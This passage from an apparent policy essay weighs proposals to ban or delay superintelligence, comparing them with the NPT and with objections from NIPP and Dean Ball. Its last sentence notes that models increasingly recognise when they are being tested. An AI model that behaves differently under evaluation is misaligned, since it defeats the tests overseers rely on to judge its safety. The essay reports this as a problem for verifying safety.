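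A prohibition would go further than the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and the others enrich uranium. It would also be fairer, because nobody would have a privileged position. Supporters include Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, who disagree on most other issues.

Miotti responds to the objection that such a treaty is unrealistic by noting that people once said the same about nonproliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This conflates nonproliferation with non-use. The NPT limits who has the weapons, while deterrence and luck had a lot to do with why nobody has used them. The claim that no country would want a superintelligence also depends on governments agreeing that they could not control it. A government that believed it could control one would have a strong motive to cheat.

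For that reason, some supporters would go further. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that member states might have to use military force against a country determined to continue. Others want a delay, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues, who propose spreading the arrival of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

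NIPP (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that arms control is the wrong approach to AI because it works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general capability that countries build from chips, factories and talent. It adds that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to catch up. That is a serious objection to an agreement nobody can verify, but less of one to a ban that inspectors could check in both Chinese and American data centres.

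In 2025, Browne and more than 800 other prominent people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, as reported by the Marketing AI Institute, asks how anyone could prove it safe without building it. He argues that governments would need an approved institution to build it, and that a group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology ever made. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

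The objection doesn't apply to a permanent ban, which would need no proof of safety and no approved builder. The signatories would find the objection harder to answer because their ban is meant to end. They could hope that research on weaker systems would provide enough evidence of safety, but test results become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests.
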